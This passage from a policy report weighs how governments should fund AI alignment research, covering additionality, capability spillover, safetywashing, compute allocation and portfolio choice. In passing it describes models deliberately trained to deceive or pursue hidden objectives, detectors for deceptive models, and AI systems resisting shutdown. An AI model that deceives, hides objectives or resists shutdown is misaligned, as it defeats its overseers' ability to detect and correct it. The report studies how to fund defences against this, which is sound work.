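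A grant that only changes who pays can still achieve something, depending on who the other funder is and what it does with the money it saves. If a foundation would have paid, and it moves its money to an alignment project 60% as good, the programme's additionality rises to 55%. A company may instead spend the savings on making its models more powerful, in which case the grant could do harm.

### How much safety research companies do

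Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety research, so outsiders count papers, people or computing power. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 company papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025, or 20% of the companies' 1,272 papers on generative AI. Academics published 438 such papers, or 14% of their generative AI research papers.

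Other measures give much lower shares. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their 11,000 or more employees. The first three companies called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research in one week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

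Papers probably exaggerate safety's share of companies' research because companies publish safety findings more readily than methods for building stronger models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post that counts the labs' publications, found that safety's share of Anthropic's output had fallen, but readers objected that labs publish too little of their capabilities work for anyone to calculate the share from public data.

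Even an accurate share would not show what a company would do if a government offered to pay. To predict that, an official has to look at the company's reasons for doing each kind of research.

### The areas companies neglect

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an IAPS report, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 by research area. Of these, 31 were on better ways of training models on human feedback, 19 were on interpretability, and another 19 were on robustness and safety evaluations. The other seven areas had 11 papers in total.

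For each area, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that three areas had few or no papers and little prospect of more:

- Model organisms of misalignment (1 paper) are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the problem. A company may fear alarming the public, inviting regulation or creating evidence that it knew of a danger.
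- Multi-agent safety (no papers) concerns harm that arises when AI systems interact. Nobody can easily tell which developer is to blame for it, so each has less reason to prevent it.
- Safety by design (2 papers) means building AI in a fundamentally safer way, for instance with mathematical proofs of how it will behave. It is speculative and unlikely to improve current products.

The forecast for model organisms now looks wrong. Anthropic has since published several such experiments. In one, published in March 2025, it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to find it. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of companies' staff and leaders out of their analysis, and those values may explain the difference. An area that companies have no commercial reason to study is still a good candidate for public money, but officials should also ask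 the companies what they plan to study.

The search also undercounted multi-agent papers. It missed relevant work from Google DeepMind, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. Companies neglected safety by design, but ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme already provides government funding in this area, so a second government that funds it adds less than the first did.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, the newer count, extends to March 2025 and finds that company papers concentrate on alignment and testing. Companies gave low priority to policy and to risks that appear after a model's release. They also published very little on the safety of AI agents, although agents were already a booming product. The evidence for a gap looks strongest for agent safety, because three of the top 11 areas in the IAPS expert survey concern multi-agent systems. But companies that sell more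 agents have more reason to make them safe, so this gap may be closing.

### Evidence from other public research

Economists have studied for decades whether public research money displaces private money or attracts it. The most reliable studies compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups are otherwise similar.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) did this for the US National Institutes of Health in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*. A grant worth about $1.7m led to roughly one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. The effect was probably small because good scientists who missed out found money elsewhere. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found a much larger effect among small energy companies. A first grant of about $150,000 from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a company's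 chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Larger follow-on grants had little effect.

Much of the difference may come from whether applicants could get funding elsewhere. Established medical researchers could turn to several funders, whereas a young energy company with an untested idea had few. An interpretability team with a strong record is much like the medical researchers, because foundations and companies want to support it. An economist with a first project on AI is more like the energy company, with fewer other funders to turn to.

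Public research funding can also lead companies to spend more on research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2023) used changes in military budgets to isolate the effect of government money. It found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by about 5%. Ministries usually welcome this, but in AI the extra private research may go into capabilities.

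Public funding can also displace private research by competing for the same researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government spending raises researchers' salaries, including at companies that receive no public money. Those companies can afford less research as a result. He calculated that studies which ignore this effect may overstate the benefits of public spending by 30% to 50%. Similarly, a grant that lets a university hire someone from a company's safety team mostly moves safety work from the company to the university.

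An alignment funder can estimate how many projects depend on its grants by following up the applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose 9 of 15 rejected projects went ahead within two years anyway. The best estimate is then that 40% of similar projects depend on the grant, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 16% to 68%. Even this rough range is better evidence than an applicant's assurance that nobody else would pay.

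### How safety research makes AI more powerful

The standard example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed the technique for safety, but it also made models much better at responding to requests, which made them better products.

Alignment research can also speed up capabilities less directly. A researcher who works out how a model reasons may show others how to make it reason better. A method that prevents embarrassing failures lets a company release a model sooner and earn money to train the next one. Doctoral students on safety grants may later take jobs in capability research.

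In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem, that a more powerful model can look like a safer one. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined these into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on various safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, with 100% meaning the same order and 0% no relationship.

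For MT-Bench, a common alignment benchmark in which an AI judge marks answers to 80 questions, the correlation with general capability was 78.7%. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, it was 62.1%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment benchmarks were about as closely tied to capability as the capability tests were. A company could raise its alignment score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would have this flaw, and recommend that designers of new benchmarks report the correlation.

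These two benchmarks measure what people like in a chatbot, a narrow idea of alignment, and the models are now old. Later work separates safety from ability better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Companies will not get this kind of honesty just by building larger models, which strengthens the case for funding research on it.

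If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capabilities, the benchmark is weak evidence of progress on safety. The correlation does not establish whether a project using the benchmark will speed up capabilities. Even when the correlation is low, a method that makes models more honest might also make them better at research. To detect this spillover, researchers have to compare a model's abilities with and without the method.

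### Gan's model of computing power

Companies order most of their chips well in advance, so if a government pays for more safety research inside a company this year, the computing power has to come from the company's other work. The economist Li Gan has modelled which work it should come from.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines an AI lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Taking computing power from customers immediately reduces the services they receive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models.

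Whether it is cheaper for the lab to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on what happens after the 18 months. If the lab can then use its research chips to serve customers, delaying the end of the research is expensive, so the computing power should come from customers. If it can't, some should come from capability research too. If research takes up more than 64% of the lab's spending on computing, capability research is the cheaper source in either case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 was for something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users, so the research share may be below 64%.

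Gan then considers a regulator who must fix the three shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. The model has 13 versions of the technology. For each version, the regulator's loss is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares for that version. In the ten versions where safety research does not advance capability, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, each extra unit of safety computing adds as much to capability as a fifth of a unit of capability research, and the loss reaches 5.9 percentage points at Gan's main budget and more at larger budgets.

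The loss can be small even when the risk of catastrophe is high. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chosen shares leave a 97% chance of catastrophe, yet the loss is zero because no affordable choice does better.

Most of the 5.9 points is a missed opportunity. In the simplest version with spillover, the regulator's shares leave a risk of 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without spillover. A regulator who had known about the spillover could have lowered the risk to 53.2%, because customers get better models sooner and that gain lets the regulator require more safety research. A ministry that gives grants has no such power over a lab's computing. For the ministry, spillover just makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, although in this version the extra safety computing brings them forward by only about six days.

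Gan's numbers describe scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moving computing power from customers to safety work early on lowers this to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. The model includes only one lab and represents its rivals as a deadline.

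A funder can learn more from Gan's comparison of uncertainties than from the risk figures. In Gan's exercise, finding out whether spillover exists would eliminate the worst loss of 5.9 points, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. An official who can fund only one study before a large commitment therefore has some reason to choose one on spillover.

### The case for accepting some spillover

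Many safety researchers reply that useful safety work often improves products, and that this is why companies adopt it. Training on human feedback spread through the industry because it made models more useful. Companies may never adopt a method that makes a model slower or less helpful.

A hypothetical comparison shows the limits of this argument. Two methods would each remove 1% of the risk from AI if developers adopted them. The plain method does not improve products and has a 10% chance of adoption, so it removes 0.1% of the risk on average. The profitable method improves products and has a 60% chance of adoption, so it removes 0.6%. But if adopted, it also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. Suppose each month of lost preparation increases the risk by about 0.8% in relative terms, or 10% for a full year. The profitable method is then still better unless it brings those systems forward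 by more than a month.

Low additionality weakens the argument, because companies will probably develop a profitable method without public money. If the grant's additionality is 20% for the profitable method and 80% for the plain one, the averages become 0.12% and 0.08%. The profitable method is then better only if it brings dangerous systems forward by less than 12 days. Low additionality also reduces the harm, since a grant does not cause an acceleration that would have happened anyway. Spillover therefore deserves the most attention in projects that no company would otherwise have carried out soon.

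### Screening a proposal

An official can check for both problems with five questions.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay if the government did not? | The applicant's other bids; written answers from foundations and companies | A company already plans the same work |
| How would a developer profit? | Estimated effects on running costs, speed and sales | One developer's likely profit exceeds the cost of the research |
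| Does the method make a model more capable? | Test results for the same model with and without it, at equal computing cost | A large gain in ability beside a small gain in safety |
| Does the measure of success just follow capability? | Its correlation with general ability across many models | A correlation near 67%, the average between ability tests |
| Could others use the findings to train stronger models? | Opinions from two specialists, one with experience of training large models | They can name a use that would save a lot of computing power |

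The official should choose the ability tests, because applicants could pick ones that their method doesn't affect. If a project hasn't produced a method yet, the funder can ask for test results at a later milestone and rely on the specialists until then. For a £50,000 grant in pure theory, a paragraph on each question is enough.

Two Alignment Project grants show how the answers might differ. Bergemann and Morris's work on incentives is unlikely to make any model more capable. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser needs closer review, because a procedure that makes training more predictable could also make it cheaper. That wouldn't be a reason to reject it, but the specialists would need to assess how much computing power it might save and whether developers are close to finding the same procedure themselves.

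A spillover is acceptable if the expected safety gain, counting only what would not happen without the public money, exceeds the expected harm from dangerous systems arriving sooner. Nobody can calculate this precisely, so the official should record the assumed acceleration in days or months, and the largest acceleration at which the project would still be worthwhile. If the specialists' estimates are far below that limit, the spillover is acceptable. If they are close to it, the official can fund only the part of the project that tests for danger, or agree with the researchers before work starts which results they will hold back.

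When the main warning sign is that a company would profit from a project, the simplest response is to ask that company to pay for it. AI companies already contribute to the Alignment Project, and a company that expects to earn more from a project than it costs should be willing to pay for most of it. A refusal suggests that the company expects less profit than the applicant claimed, or that it hopes the government will pay.

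When a government funds work inside a company, it also needs to check that the company does not cut its own safety research in response. The company could report how much computing it used for safety research in the year before the grant and in each year after. Anthropic has begun to report its safety computing voluntarily, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It is harder to verify that companies label their computing correctly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work, with details such as the model and data involved, to distinguish capability research from other work. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, but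 it would probably not show whether a company had quietly reduced a safety share that was only 6% to begin with. A ministry should therefore also ask for the names of the staff on the project and what they were working on before.

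## Building a portfolio under uncertainty

The value of an alignment research programme often depends on what else a department funds, because several programmes may rest on the same assumption or offer rival solutions to the same problem. A department that ranks programmes by their estimated value and funds from the top until the money runs out will therefore often fail to build the best portfolio.

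### Projects that fail together

Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects that each aim to build a detector for deceptive models. Projects A and B both assume that deception leaves a readable trace in a model's internal activity. There is a 40% chance that this is true, and if it is, each project has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other. Each therefore has a 20% chance of success overall. Project C uses an unrelated idea and has a 15% chance of success.

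A and B have the best individual chances, but together they produce at least one detector only 30% of the time (a 40% chance that the assumption holds, multiplied by a 75% chance that at least one project then works). A and C produce at least one detector 32% of the time, which is 1 − (0.80 × 0.85). C is a better choice than B to pair with A as long as C's chance of success is above 12.5%.

This result depends on one detector being enough. If two detectors would catch different cases and their benefits added up, the funder should choose A and B, which produce 0.4 detectors on average, against 0.35 for A and C. If each project were useless without the other, as a detector might be without a way to retrain the models it catches, the shared assumption would be an advantage, because A and B both succeed 10% of the time and A and C only 3%. An official therefore needs to know whether two projects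 are substitutes or complements before considering the assumptions they share.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for weaknesses that real alignment methods share. They start from the common idea of combining several imperfect safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the same conditions defeat all of them, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

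Dung and Mai judge seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. Their judgements imply very different overlaps for different pairs.

| Pair of methods | Conditions that could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Training on human feedback; training on another AI's feedback | Five: extreme or sudden gains in ability; early deception; narrow retraining that causes broad misbehaviour; answers that are as hard to check as to produce; good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations |
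| Debate; representation engineering (finding and altering the internal patterns that stand for concepts such as honesty) | One: good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations |
| Representation engineering; LawZero's Scientist AI | None |

Two methods with no weakness in common can still fail together. Representation engineering may fail if models learn to deceive early in training, and developers may not use Scientist AI if they won't accept a safer but less capable system. A race between companies could plausibly cause both problems at once.

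The judgements are also rough, as Dung and Mai acknowledge. In their table, iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, has no weakness to deception or to collusion between AIs. Yet they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The discrepancy matters because they name iterated amplification, along with Scientist AI, as having the fewest weaknesses.

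The overall pattern Dung and Mai find is more believable than any single entry. The methods that are cheap for companies to use share most of their weaknesses, because they all modify the same standard way of training. The methods that avoid those weaknesses are more expensive or reduce performance. Dung and Mai suggest that public programmes are better placed than companies to develop these methods, since a ministry doesn't fall behind a competitor by doing so. But developers would still have to accept the extra expense or reduced performance when using them.

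Projects in different disciplines can still fail together if they rely on the same assumption. The AI Security Institute describes the Alignment Project's first 60 grants as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but a mathematician and an economist could both assume that developers will give outsiders access to their models. A funder could ask each applicant for the two or three assumptions most likely to undermine the project, then add up how much of its budget depends on each one.

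### Paying in stages

A hypothetical £10m programme has a 20% chance of producing a method worth £40m. Its expected benefit is £8m, which is £2m less than it costs, so a department that must fund all of it or none of it should turn it down.

Now suppose that, as with project A, the 20% combines a 40% chance that an assumption holds with a 50% chance of success if it does. If spending the first £1m shows whether the assumption holds, the department can stop when it does not. When it does, the remaining £9m buys a 50% chance of £40m, an expected gain of £11m. The expected gain from the whole programme is (40% × £11m) − £1m, or £3.4m. The chance of success is still 20%, but being able to stop adds £5.4m to the programme's expected value. This option value comes entirely from saving £9m in the 60% of cases where the assumption fails.

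How far staging helps depends on when the answer comes and how reliable it is:

- Every extra £1m that the department must spend before it learns the answer lowers the expected gain by £0.6m. If the answer takes more than about £6.7m, the programme loses money again.
- If the first stage gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the expected gain falls to £1.4m. At less than about 65%, it is negative.
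- If pausing to look at the results makes the method late, the method is worth less. The staged programme breaks even when the method's value has fallen from £40m to £23m. A year's delay could easily do that much damage if dangerous systems are two years away.

Staging can also make a shared assumption useful, because one test then informs decisions about several projects. Suppose B would also cost £9m after the £1m test, and only one method needs to work. Funding A and B at the same time after a good result gives an expected gain of £3.8m. Funding A first, and B only if A fails, gives £5.6m but takes about twice as long. A department that expects very capable AI soon may have to fund both at once and accept the smaller gain.

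This option value is lost if the department is unwilling to stop funding, a problem that stage gates are meant to solve. An analysis will also miss it if the model includes only one decision, as *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D* (Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis, 2015) points out. The paper adds that it is an open question whether modelling more than two or three decisions would add much insight, so a simple two-stage calculation like this one may be enough.

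Some research is worth having in reserve for the same reason. Dung and Mai's example is a method for training AI systems not to resist being shut down. Developers may never need it, but if such resistance becomes a serious problem, they could switch to a method that already exists.

### Sorting projects by scenario

Many of the assumptions behind alignment projects are about the conditions in which their results will be used. Three questions cover much of the disagreement. Will very capable AI arrive early, say within three years, or late? Will developers build it with today's methods or new ones? Will they cooperate by giving researchers access and adopting safety methods, even when these put them at a disadvantage? Two answers to each question make eight scenarios.

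A funder can mark the scenarios in which each project would be useful, then add up the funding for each scenario. Here is a hypothetical £30m portfolio.

| Project | Budget | Arrival of very capable AI | How developers build it | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for present models | £12m | Early or late | Today's methods | Cooperative |
| Interpretability of present models | £9m | Late | Today's methods | Cooperative |
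| A new, safer design | £6m | Late | New methods | Cooperative |
| Tests that need no help from the developer | £3m | Early or late | Either | Either |

If very capable AI arrives late, from today's methods and cooperative developers, £24m will have gone to something useful. That falls to £3m if it arrives early from new methods, and in all four scenarios with uncooperative developers. None of the four projects looks odd by itself, so a panel that assessed them one at a time would probably not have noticed that nine-tenths of the money depends on developers cooperating.

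A scenario deserves more funding the likelier it is and the more difference research would make in it. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, but a project aimed at early arrival would avert five times as much harm as one aimed at late arrival, because fewer people will have prepared. The early project is then worth more (20% × 5 = 1, against 80% × 1 = 0.8). In other scenarios research may achieve very little however much is spent, for example where developers refuse every safety method that puts them at any disadvantage.

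### The National Research Council's energy panels

Energy departments have faced the same problem for decades, because the value of a new technology depends on oil prices, climate policy and rival technologies. The best-documented official attempt to deal with it was in the United States, where Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to evaluate the Department of Energy's applied research. The first study reviewed 23 years of past research and found some large commercial successes, such as better refrigerator compressors, alongside costly failures. Later studies tried to estimate benefits in advance.

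The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) tested the method on six programmes. A separate panel of experts assessed each one in two meetings:

1. The panel drew a decision tree, a diagram of the possible technical and commercial outcomes with a probability for each.
2. It did this twice, once with the department's support and once without, to allow for what industry or other countries would have done anyway.
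3. It estimated the benefits of each outcome in three scenarios: a reference case, high oil and gas prices, and a carbon price of $100 a ton.
4. It subtracted the expected benefits without support from those with support.

These were the economic benefits. The panels listed environmental and security benefits separately, mostly in physical units such as barrels of oil.

| Programme | Cost to complete | Reference case | High oil and gas prices | Carbon price |
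|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid cars | $567m | $5.9bn to $7.2bn | $27.5bn to $28.2bn | $7.3bn to $8.5bn |
| Power from gasified coal | $750m | $6.4bn to $7.8bn | $7bn to $47bn | Not given |
| Carbon sequestration | $875m | Not given | Not given | $3.5bn |
| Chemical industry | $75m | $534m | $950m | $550m |
| Natural gas exploration | $140m | $220m | $590m | $300m |
| Small local power generation | $205m | $57m | $46m | $64m |

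Hybrid cars are worth far more than they cost in every scenario, so a government can fund them without forecasting the oil price. Local power generation costs more than its economic benefits in every scenario, so funding it needs some other justification. Sequestration, which means capturing carbon dioxide and storing it, pays off only if the government puts a price on carbon. If it is worth nothing otherwise, the programme's expected benefits exceed its cost only when the chance of a carbon price is above 25%.

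Many alignment methods resemble carbon sequestration because developers gain nothing by using them unless regulators or customers require it. But research can also be valuable when policy fails. In one set of results from the 2015 study by Baker and colleagues, some of the highest research budgets came from a scenario with severe climate damage and no limits on emissions. Only cheaper clean technology held emissions down in that scenario, and people would adopt it to save money. A ministry that expects no regulation of AI should therefore favour safety methods that cost developers little.

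The National Research Council warns against using the ratio of benefits to costs to decide where extra money should go. Suppose one programme returns ten times its £5m budget, and £5m is enough to complete its work. Another returns three times its £5m budget and could do so again with a second £5m. The next £5m should go to the second programme. The Council advises redrawing the decision tree for a larger budget and comparing the results.

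The Council left it to officials to weigh the three scenarios, and asked only for a balance of projects with acceptable results in all three. It did not evaluate the six programmes as a portfolio, although it saw that they interact. Success with gasified coal, for instance, appeared to increase the role of local generation in meeting peak demand. Later work addressed such interactions. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, for example, proposes a method that accounts for how technologies replace or reinforce one another.

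The National Research Council's task was to test a method, and it was not asked to recommend which programmes to expand or cut. Some panels doubted their own estimates because they lacked good information. The Council urged the department to repeat the exercise every three years for all its applied energy programmes. A decade later, in *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, Díaz Anadón, Baker and Bosetti still found decisions on public energy research "generally opaque", and said outsiders could not tell where the assumptions came from or which goals had priority.

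### Portfolios that survive disagreement

Researchers have since combined expert elicitation with computer models of the economy. The experts estimate how far a given research budget would cut the cost of a technology, and the economic model calculates what the cheaper technology would be worth. Díaz Anadón and colleagues reviewed this work and found that the best portfolio depends on the experts, the economic model and the rule for choosing. An official who sees only one set of results therefore can't tell how much they would change if any of these were different.

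One response is to look for portfolios that make sense whichever experts are right. In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo considered five technologies, each with a low, middle or high research budget, which gives 243 possible portfolios. They used expert judgements collected by three teams, at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and FEEM, an Italian research institute. For each team's judgements, they calculated the expected cost of limiting global warming to about 2°C with each portfolio. They then discarded any portfolio if another did at least as well on all three teams' judgements and better on at least one.

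Thirteen portfolios survived. Based on the costs that Baker and colleagues published, the method should also have removed three of them, since each costs more than another survivor on all three sets of judgements. Either way, the method removes about 95% of the options without anyone having to say which experts they trust.

Every surviving portfolio includes the high budget for electricity from biomass and at least the middle budget for nuclear power. A government can therefore settle those two budgets while the argument about solar power and biofuels continues. Ruling out one team's judgements later would not overturn these choices, although adding a fourth team with very different views might. Further study should concentrate on the projects that appear in only some surviving portfolios, because studying the others could not change the decision.

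A ministry could do the same for alignment with estimates from groups such as academics, company researchers and security specialists. It would need probabilities of success at two or three budget levels, which the published expert rankings do not include. If the groups disagreed about everything, no project would appear in all the surviving portfolios, and the exercise would barely narrow the choice.

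### Minimax regret

The funder still has to choose one of the remaining portfolios. If the experts' probabilities are credible enough to average, the simplest rule is to choose the portfolio with the highest expected value. If they aren't, two well-known alternatives are maxmin, which selects the portfolio whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which selects the portfolio whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a portfolio turns out than the best choice in hindsight.

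Suppose a large programme would gain £100m if optimistic experts are right and lose £20m if pessimistic ones are, while a small programme would gain £30m or lose £2m. A department following the worst-case rule would choose the small programme, because it could lose at most £2m rather than £20m. A department following minimax regret would compare how much worse off each choice could leave it than the alternative. Choosing the small programme could leave it £70m worse off, and choosing the large one £18m, so it would choose the large programme.

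The table shows which of the energy portfolios each rule selects. The cost columns give the expected cost of meeting the climate target according to each team's experts.

| Rule | Research budget a year | Harvard | FEEM | UMass | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each team | $59m | $21.8tn | $24.4tn | $15.2tn | $1.7tn |
| Minimax regret | $78m | $21.5tn | $24.2tn | $16.2tn | $1.4tn |
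| Worst case | $239m | $21.3tn | $22.7tn | $20.0tn | $4.9tn |

The worst-case rule depends only on the FEEM column, where costs are highest. Its portfolio costs $1.4tn less than the minimax regret portfolio under the FEEM figures, but $3.8tn more if the UMass experts are right. That is a poor trade unless the government has a particular reason to worry that the FEEM figures are correct.

The worst-case rule can lead to more or less research spending than minimax regret, depending on whether the worst case is one where research fails or one where the world badly needs it. The 2015 study by Baker and colleagues found that the worst-case rule tended to lead to smaller research budgets than minimax regret. In the later study, it led to a budget three times as large, although both studies draw on the same three teams of experts. For alignment, an official who fears wasting money and an official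 who fears a catastrophe could therefore both claim to be following the worst-case rule.

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. In the hypothetical example, a third programme might gain £80m if the pessimists are right and lose £50m if the optimists are. Adding it would raise the small programme's largest regret to £82m and the large programme's to £100m, while its own would be £150m. The rule would then pick the small programme instead of the large one, even though the new option ranks last. An applicant or official who can add options can therefore influence the result. Departments that use the rule should settle the list of options before applying it and check whether removing any one option changes the answer.

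### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making uses a model to find the conditions under which a plan would fail, without first asking how likely they are. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a repeated exchange between analysts and decision-makers, who look for a course of action that does acceptably well in many possible futures. People who disagree about the inputs can still take part, because nobody has to accept anyone else's forecast.

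In the hypothetical £5m programme with five uncertain links, 79 of the 243 combinations of values lose money. In 54 of those 79, the share of the risk that the method would remove is at its low value. When that share and the baseline risk are both at their low values, all 27 combinations lose money.

The test shows that the programme fails if AI is already fairly safe and the method addresses only a very small part of the risk. The department then changes the plan and runs the test again. It might spend the first £500,000 measuring how many planted deceptions the method catches, or add a second project that targets a different part of the risk. It repeats this process until the remaining failures are acceptable.

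The method's strength is that it doesn't need probabilities, but this also means that 79 failures in 243 combinations does not show how often the programme would fail. Any plan will fail in more combinations if an analyst adds more pessimistic values. The people who choose the ranges and decide what counts as acceptable still have a great deal of influence, so they should include someone who opposes the programme.

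These methods are also slow and demanding, which may explain why governments use them so little. Trancik and colleagues write that many research insights never reach decision-makers, perhaps because existing models are too inconvenient or opaque. They recommend simpler models that officials can run themselves. For a £30m alignment fund, a table of scenarios and a spreadsheet with a few hundred combinations are probably as much as anyone will use.

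### When to concentrate

Trancik and colleagues think it is often appropriate to spread investment across all the options when nobody can forecast how technologies will respond to funding, until more information arrives. Alignment research may well be in that position. Energy forecasters can check their experts against decades of prices, but alignment has no comparable record. In early comparisons, models based on such price data predicted costs better than the experts did.

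Portfolio models give mixed evidence on how widely to spread funding. Baker and Solak (2011) found that the best energy portfolio under a fixed budget was highly diversified. Díaz Anadón and colleagues reviewed several such studies and found that portfolios become less diverse as budgets tighten, with some technologies receiving nothing. These findings are compatible, since a fixed budget can still be large. A funder with very little money should probably not spread it as widely as a funder with a lot.

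Each grant has to be large enough to achieve something. Suppose a funder has £6m, and a £2m grant gives a team a 20% chance of finding a method that works. Three such grants produce at least one success 49% of the time. The funder could instead make 12 grants of £500,000. If each has only a 2% chance of success, because the teams can't afford the computing power they need, the chance of at least one success is 22%. If each has an 8% chance, it is 63%. The two plans are equally good when each small grant has about a 5.4% chance, so small grants are better if their individual chance of success is noticeably more than a quarter of a large grant's.

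The smallest useful grant will differ between kinds of research. If the Alignment Project spent its whole £27m on 60 grants, the average would be £450,000, enough for a little over one researcher for a year at $500,000 including computing. This could be plenty for a theorist with a doctoral student, and far too little for a team that has to train large models. Whole programmes also have a minimum useful size. The National Research Council noted that a programme with a shrinking budget probably stops being viable at some point, though it allowed that a small one might be justified to maintain a federal presence. One of its panels thought that federal money for local power generation encouraged states to fund similar work.

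A small funder also has less need to diversify, because other funders already support a range of projects. Safety depends on the mix of all the research in the world, whoever pays for it. Suppose other funders have put £100m into one area and £5m into another, and the first is three times as important. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to the money already there, the next pound does almost seven times as much good in the neglected area. A country with £5m to spend should put all of it there, even though its own portfolio will then look too narrow.

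To choose neglected areas, a government needs to know what other funders support, and its entry into an area may deter a foundation from funding it. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing their plans before they commit. A country too small to run a competition can pay into a larger fund, as Canada did with its C$1m for the Alignment Project, and ask for its share to go to a few projects that fill a gap.

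A medium-sized funder can support research that relies on several different assumptions, and concentrate its money for each assumption on one team. With £6m, it might give three teams £2m each: one studying the internal activity of current models, one working on a different AI design, and one building tests that work without a developer's help. It would turn down a fourth team that relied on the same assumption as the first, even if reviewers scored it higher than the third.

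## Choosing between grants, institutes, prizes and other instruments

Once a government has chosen what to fund, it can give grants, hire its own researchers or offer a prize to whoever solves a problem. These instruments differ in who loses money when the research fails. Suppose an attempt at a problem costs £400,000 and has a 20% chance of success. With a grant, the government pays the £400,000 and usually gets no solution. With a prize, a team will try only if the prize is at least £2m, because it expects to win one time in five. The government pays £400,000 per attempt on average either way, but with a prize a team that fails loses its own money, which few university groups could afford.

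The instruments also differ in what officials have to know before they start.

| Instrument | What the government must know first | Who bears the cost of failure | Speed | Fit with results nobody can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Which proposals are credible | Government | Weeks or months per decision | Fair, if reviewers can follow the reasoning |
| Programme-manager agency | Which goal to pursue and whom to trust with it | Government | Fast once the manager is in post | Fair, but managers prefer goals they can test |
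| In-house institute | Which skills to hire | Government | Slow to build, then fast | Good, because staff can change direction |
| Long-term centre | Which people will do good work for ten years | Government | Slow | Best |
| Prize | Exactly what counts as success | Entrants | Quick to launch, with no certain end | Poor |
| Advance purchase commitment | The specification, the price and the likely demand | Developers | Slow | Poor |
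| Computing or model access | Who can use it well and securely | Provider and researchers | Fast if a company agrees | Fair, for work that needs large models |

Open grants need the least foresight from the funder, since researchers supply the ideas, but they take up a lot of staff time. The AI Security Institute can take ten weeks to award a Challenge Fund grant of at most £200,000. It allows two to four weeks to sift first applications, about two weeks for a full application and up to four for the decision. During the second stage, one of its researchers helps each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal.

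A long-term centre makes sense when the government trusts the people more than any particular plan. Britain's Medical Research Council set up Max Perutz's small unit in Cambridge in 1947. The unit took 11 years to produce the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, and annual targets might have ended it before then. But the same patience would also protect a centre that was making no progress, and a long-term centre is a poor choice for anyone who expects dangerous AI within three years.

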